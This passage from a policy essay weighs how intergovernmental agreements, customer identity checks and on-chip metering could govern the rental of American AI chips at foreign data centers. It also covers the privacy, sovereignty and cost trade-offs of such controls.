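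A rental agreement needs a separate provision for resale. Nuclear and arms agreements already require the next holder to accept the original conditions, and a rental agreement could require the same of resellers. The reseller in the example would have to accept the customer rules, name any client using more than, say, 20 chips, and impose the same duty on any broker it sold to. It could keep the names of smaller clients confidential. Because a client could avoid being named by splitting its use across ten small accounts, the reseller would also have to look for accounts with the same owner, payment source or project.

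A company's registered address is not enough to establish who the customer is, as the Singapore subsidiary shows. An agreement should require operators to identify the customer's ultimate parent, the people who control it, and whoever pays the bill. It also needs a rule for joint ventures, because an "ultimate parent" test may not give a clear answer if a Chinese company and a Saudi company each own half of the customer.

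The governments would also have to choose whether to cover weights. Leaving them out would be simpler, and the United States could still refuse a training run. If they included weights, they should exempt transfers back to the United States, set a minimum training size and say what happens when a developer publishes a model. They should also avoid copying the nuclear clause on changes in "form or content", because developers constantly adjust finished models and would need consent each time.

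Another gap to fill is who is responsible for exported model weights. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider risked aiding a violation if its customer exported a model unlawfully (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). A provider usually can't tell where a customer sends a downloaded file. It would be fairer to make the customer responsible for exports and require the provider only to keep records of large training runs.

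Most customers should never need an individual decision. The agreement could give advance consent for the Kenyan ministry, the American developer and similar customers, leaving only large customers from listed countries for review. Japan's agreement shows why the consent should have a ceiling. For example, a host country might get approval to rent up to 1,000 chips in total to Chinese commercial customers, and have to make individual requests above that. The operator could then let the subsidiary grow to 500 chips without waiting for American approval, and the United States would know the maximum it had agreed to.

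Suspension would be easier to carry out than in nuclear trade because, as Egan and Heim point out, a provider can restrict digital access at any stage. The legal terms would still be hard to negotiate. Japan's agreement lets the United States suspend consent only in extreme circumstances, which would be too slow for a customer caught passing accounts to an army. But suspension can also be too abrupt, as when Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 left customers around the world without a service and gave them no notice. A reasonable compromise would let the United States have a single customer cut off within a day and give its reasons later, but require it to consult the host government before suspending the whole arrangement. Customers should also have time to retrieve their own data, though not necessarily a model they trained in breach of the terms.

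### Checks on customers

Banks must verify their clients' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim proposed extending it to companies that provide large amounts of AI computing power. Providers would verify identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. A new team in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry and regularly review the threshold as training methods improved.

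They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud because they thought it would take business from American companies and encourage China to rely on its own chips or find other providers. Instead, they suggested limiting access to large amounts of computing for companies on the Entity List. The November rule covers far more customers. Under their proposal, the Singapore subsidiary might have had to accept monitoring, but it could have kept its 500 chips unless it was on the list or the government had another reason to stop it.

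Governments have tried parts of this. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered reporting of clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 6,700 B300 chips at their 4-bit speed, more than thirty times the number needed to reach the November threshold. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales, in the Federal Register (2026), leave identity checks to the Chinese buyer, which would find it hard to refuse a customer its own government favors.

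The main weakness of customer checks is that each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates the checks as feasible in the near term but warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several, or move to another country. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem and wanted providers to cooperate, with government guidance on sharing information without breaking competition law.

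An agreement between governments could help more. If the host government had to report on all its data centers, it could add the subsidiary's 150 chips at one site to the 150 at another, which neither operator could do alone. The government would still miss chips the subsidiary rented in a third country. Two governments with similar agreements could compare totals, much as nuclear suppliers compare accounts, provided their operators identified the same company in the same way.

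Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and left large-scale use of finished models for later work. That omission matters more now. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A company can easily spread the running of its models over many small providers. Identity checks at each provider would still identify an honest customer, but adding up that customer's total use would be much harder.

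### What the hardware could measure

The simplest technical evidence is already in the operator's billing system. Ansari examined twenty hardware-level ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing, and rated billing and usage records as deployable now. These records show which chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. In the example, they would show the subsidiary's move from 150 to 500 chips on the day it happened. They would not help if the operator were hiding the customer, because the operator keeps the records.

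Software can also estimate what a customer is doing without reading the customer's program, because training produces characteristic patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Such classifiers could help an operator notice when a customer that claimed to be recommending products had started training a chatbot. But the result came from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Even if no customer cheated, an operator that classified 100 jobs would get about five wrong, so it should question a customer before imposing a penalty.

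Electricity meters give an outsider a rougher check. They can show that a large data center is running, but training a model can produce much the same readings as a climate simulation. They are also too coarse to pick out the subsidiary's extra 350 chips. Nvidia's eight-chip B300 system draws about 14 kilowatts, or 1.75 per chip, so all 35,000 chips would use about 61 megawatts before cooling. The extra chips would account for 1 percent of that, and many of them might have been drawing power for someone else's work anyway.

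Meters inside the chips would be more precise. One proposal in Ansari's survey would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip that stop working when a paid or licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand such blocks, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. A second proposal would seal a single supervising processor in an enclosure with the chip. This processor would be easier to protect but might slow down everything that passes through it. The cheapest option would adapt the fault-finding counters that H100s already have, which Ansari considers the easiest to tamper with.

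None of these designs was ready in April 2026, when Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have meters. Work begun that month would produce widespread coverage between late 2031 and 2034. By then the invented operator's B300s would be near the end of their useful lives, and its customers' contracts might have expired. Ansari also worries that chip manufacturing will become less concentrated in the meantime, making it harder to get every important manufacturer to install the meters.

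A perfect meter could count the operations on the reseller's 2,000 chips, and a location tracker could confirm that all 35,000 chips were still in the Gulf. Neither could identify the company behind an account, which is the hardest problem in the example. Hardware can check an operator's statements about quantities and places, but checking ownership still requires documents, payment records and someone willing to ask questions.

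Ansari argues that governments should adopt the more realistic standard of equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals IAEA inspectors use, rather than wait for chips nobody can tamper with. This standard would suit a rental agreement, because a broken seal could trigger an inspection and the United States could hold back the next delivery until the operator explained the break. It would be less useful against a government that was willing to lose future deliveries.

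### Privacy, sovereignty and cost

Egan and Heim argue that monitoring the amount of computing requires no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already know how much each customer uses. They are right about the operator, but privacy becomes a problem when the operator has to report to a foreign government. The Kenyan ministry might not mind Washington knowing about a tax chatbot, but Kenya's intelligence service would object to the same report about its own account. The reseller's client list may be its most valuable commercial secret, and competitors such as large American cloud companies would like to see it.

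A threshold removes most of this problem, because small customers never appear in a report. For larger customers, the host government could keep the names and send the United States only the totals for each listed country, releasing a name when a total looked wrong. This would protect the Kenyan ministry completely, since Kenya isn't a listed country. But Washington would have to trust the host government's classification of the reseller's clients. The IAEA reduces the need for that trust in nuclear trade, but data centers have no comparable international inspectorate. An independent auditor that both governments accepted would be the closest substitute.

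The sovereignty objection is strongest against the November rule, because the host government never agreed to it. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so a host government could fairly ask why its own industry should lose a customer that an American competitor is allowed to accept.

American officials can answer that nobody has a right to buy American chips, and that a supplier may set terms for scarce and dangerous technology. This argument is good for future deliveries but less persuasive for chips that arrived before the terms existed, particularly when the operator had signed a five-to-seven-year contract that the Carnegie Endowment described as perfectly legal at the time. A negotiated clause would deal with the objection better than a regulation can, especially if it bound both sides. The US–UK nuclear agreement and the recycling arrangement with South Korea also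 put duties on the United States. For rented chips, the equivalent duty would be to apply the same threshold to data centers in the United States.

Negotiation would take longer, and Chinese companies could use the delay to reserve more capacity. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. This risk is a reason to keep a regulation in force during the talks. The talks are still worth holding because the host government can inspect a building and demand ownership records, and BIS can do neither.

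SemiAnalysis has already tracked US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That figure probably overstates the eventual loss, since some of the delayed business may resume under a license and operators may find other customers for the chips. But it covers less than three weeks and excludes customers who never asked for a contract. SemiAnalysis also says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China itself. If renting becomes much harder, smuggled chips become more valuable, so some of the money spent on policing rentals would have to go to tracking hardware.

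The administrative burden of a rental clause would be smaller than operators tend to suggest. If the invented data center rented out every chip, at most 174 customers could have more than 200 chips each at once, and only those with a Chinese or other listed parent would need an individual decision. Identity checks on everyone else would add to costs, but large cloud customers already sign contracts, pass credit checks and talk to the operator's engineers. Delay would be the main burden, so a fixed deadline for routine decisions, with advance consent up to the agreed ceiling, would help the operator more than a looser test with no deadline.
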